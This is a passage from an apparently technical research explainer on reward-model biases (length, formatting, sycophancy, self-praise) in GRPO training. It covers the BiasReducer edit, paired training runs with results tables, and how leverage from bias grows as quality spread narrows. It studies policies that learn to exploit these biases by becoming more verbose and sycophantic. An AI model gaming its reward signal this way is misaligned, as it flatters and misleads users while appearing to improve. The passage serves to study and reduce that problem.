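They consider seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. An auxiliary network learns to detect each attribute in $h$, using natural differences between answers and, for all but hedging, deliberate rewrites. For each attribute, they then compute $C$, the direction in which $h$ tends to change as the attribute increases, and reduce the weights along it:

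$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w\cdot C}{C\cdot C}\,C .$$

At $\lambda = 1$, the edited score has no linear correlation with the detected attribute on the data used to compute $C$. Smaller values remove part of the correlation, and larger values reverse its sign.

The edit can also remove information about quality. Suppose $h$ has only two numbers, for quality and length, and the weights are 1 and 0.5. If longer answers tend to be better, $C$ might be (0.6, 0.8). With $\lambda = 1$, the weights become 0.4 and −0.3, so the reward model penalizes length and responds less to quality. With $\lambda = 0.5$, they become 0.7 and 0.1, which is the better edit here. Liu and colleagues choose the $\lambda$ that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than two percentage points. This choice may not minimize the remaining bias.

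For a new set of prompts, BiasReducer ranks the attributes by how strongly they affect scores on those prompts and combines up to four edits. Liu and colleagues tested it on pairs of answers in which people preferred one even though the other was at least 30% longer and at least as heavily formatted. RM-Mistral-7B, the reward model later used for training, agreed with people on 20% of these pairs before the edits and 56% after. Average agreement across five reward models rose from 33% to 51%.

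### The paired training runs

Liu and colleagues used GRPO to train each of two policies twice, once with the original Mistral reward model and once with the edited one. Both runs for each policy used the same starting policy, prompts, KL penalty and schedule. After 80 rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 rated answers to 100 held-out prompts for quality on a scale of 1 to 10 and marked unnecessary verbosity and sycophancy.

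| Policy | Reward model | Quality | Too verbose | Sycophantic | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

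These pairs are good evidence that a policy learns a reward model's bias and that reducing the bias changes what the policy learns. With the original reward model, Qwen's answers became much more verbose and hardly any better. The edit cut the share of verbose answers by 16 percentage points for Qwen and 15 for Llama. With 100 prompts, the sampling error of each difference is roughly seven points if we treat the samples as independent. The sycophancy results are less certain because the counts are small. The edit reduced the number of sycophantic answers from 8 to 4 for Qwen and from 11 to 3 for Llama. Claude also checked for unsupported confidence, but Liu and colleagues don't publish those figures.

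The quality of Llama's answers was practically the same with either reward model, so the extra verbosity didn't measurably lower it. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a bias can add an irrelevant feature without making the answers worse.

The results don't show whether narrowing made the bias stronger. A smaller bonus should reduce verbosity whether or not the policy's answers become alike. If narrowing did strengthen the bias, the edit should also matter little at first and more later, but Liu and colleagues report results only at the end of training. They also don't report the policies' entropy, diversity or score spread.

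Their closest check on timing uses best-of-$N$ selection, in which an untrained policy writes $N$ answers and the reward model picks one. With 16, 64 and 256 answers, the edits reduced the share of verbose picks by 10, 9 and 6 points for Qwen and by 13, 15 and 12 points for Llama. The benefit didn't grow with stronger selection. But the policy stays fixed in this test, so its answers can't become more alike.

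Results can be broken down by reward spread. *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (2026), which reduces noise in GRPO's rewards, sorts groups by their spread under ordinary GRPO. Compared with GRPO, the method raised the average reward by 10.4 points in the groups with the widest spread and lowered it by 1.4 in those with the narrowest. These results concern noise and use the reward itself as the measure of benefit, so they don't show how a fixed bias behaves. Breaking down Liu and colleagues' runs the same way, with outside ratings of quality and verbosity, would test the narrowing prediction directly.

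BiasReducer would also make leverage easier to track during training. Both versions of the last layer can score every answer with almost no extra computation. The spread of the difference between the two scores within a group, divided by the spread of the edited score, would estimate bias leverage at each step. The estimate would be rough because the edit removes some information about quality and leaves some bias, but a rising ratio is what the narrowing account predicts.

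### Acting on the bias or on the spread

Halving the bias has the same effect on leverage as doubling the quality spread. In the self-praise example, the bonus is 0.2, the quality spread is 0.2, there is no judge noise, and half the answers praise themselves.

| | No change | Bonus halved | Quality spread doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias leverage | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bias's share of score variance | 20% | 6% | 6% |
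| Chance that self-praise wins | 76% | 64% | 64% |
| Push on self-praise, undivided | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| Push on self-praise, divided by the standard deviation | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Push on quality, divided by the standard deviation | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.39 |

The wider spread has an advantage in the last row because the policy has better answers to learn from. But without the division, it doesn't change the push toward self-praise. With a KL penalty of strength 0.2 and enough training, self-praise would still reach 73% of answers, compared with 62% if the bonus were halved.

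Lowering the bonus requires access to the reward model and a list of suspected biases, and it may reduce accuracy. It also protects only partly against narrowing. If the quality spread later falls from 0.2 to 0.1, leverage with the halved bonus returns to 0.5.

Widening the quality spread can mean accepting worse answers. For right-or-wrong tasks, raising the standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.2 on a nearly mastered prompt requires letting the success rate fall from 99% to about 96%. Harder prompts can provide the same spread without making the policy worse, as long as the developer has enough of them and the judge's scores still separate good answers from bad. Entropy-preserving training is a less direct way to widen the spread, since it may vary the wording or length of answers more than their quality.

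Selecting prompts by reward spread carries a similar risk. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) shows that GRPO's learning signal is strongest where the rewards in a group vary most. Selecting for that variation favours prompts the policy solves about half the time if the checker is reliable, but with a biased judge it can also favour prompts whose answers differ mainly in length or self-praise.

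Adding a diversity reward widens the spread of rewards but not necessarily the spread of quality. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) adds one so that groups whose answers all earn the same accuracy reward still produce an update. In such a group, the diversity reward alone determines the ranking, however small its coefficient. *EFRame* (2025) describes the same problem with a length reward. When every answer is wrong, the shorter ones receive positive advantages just for being short.
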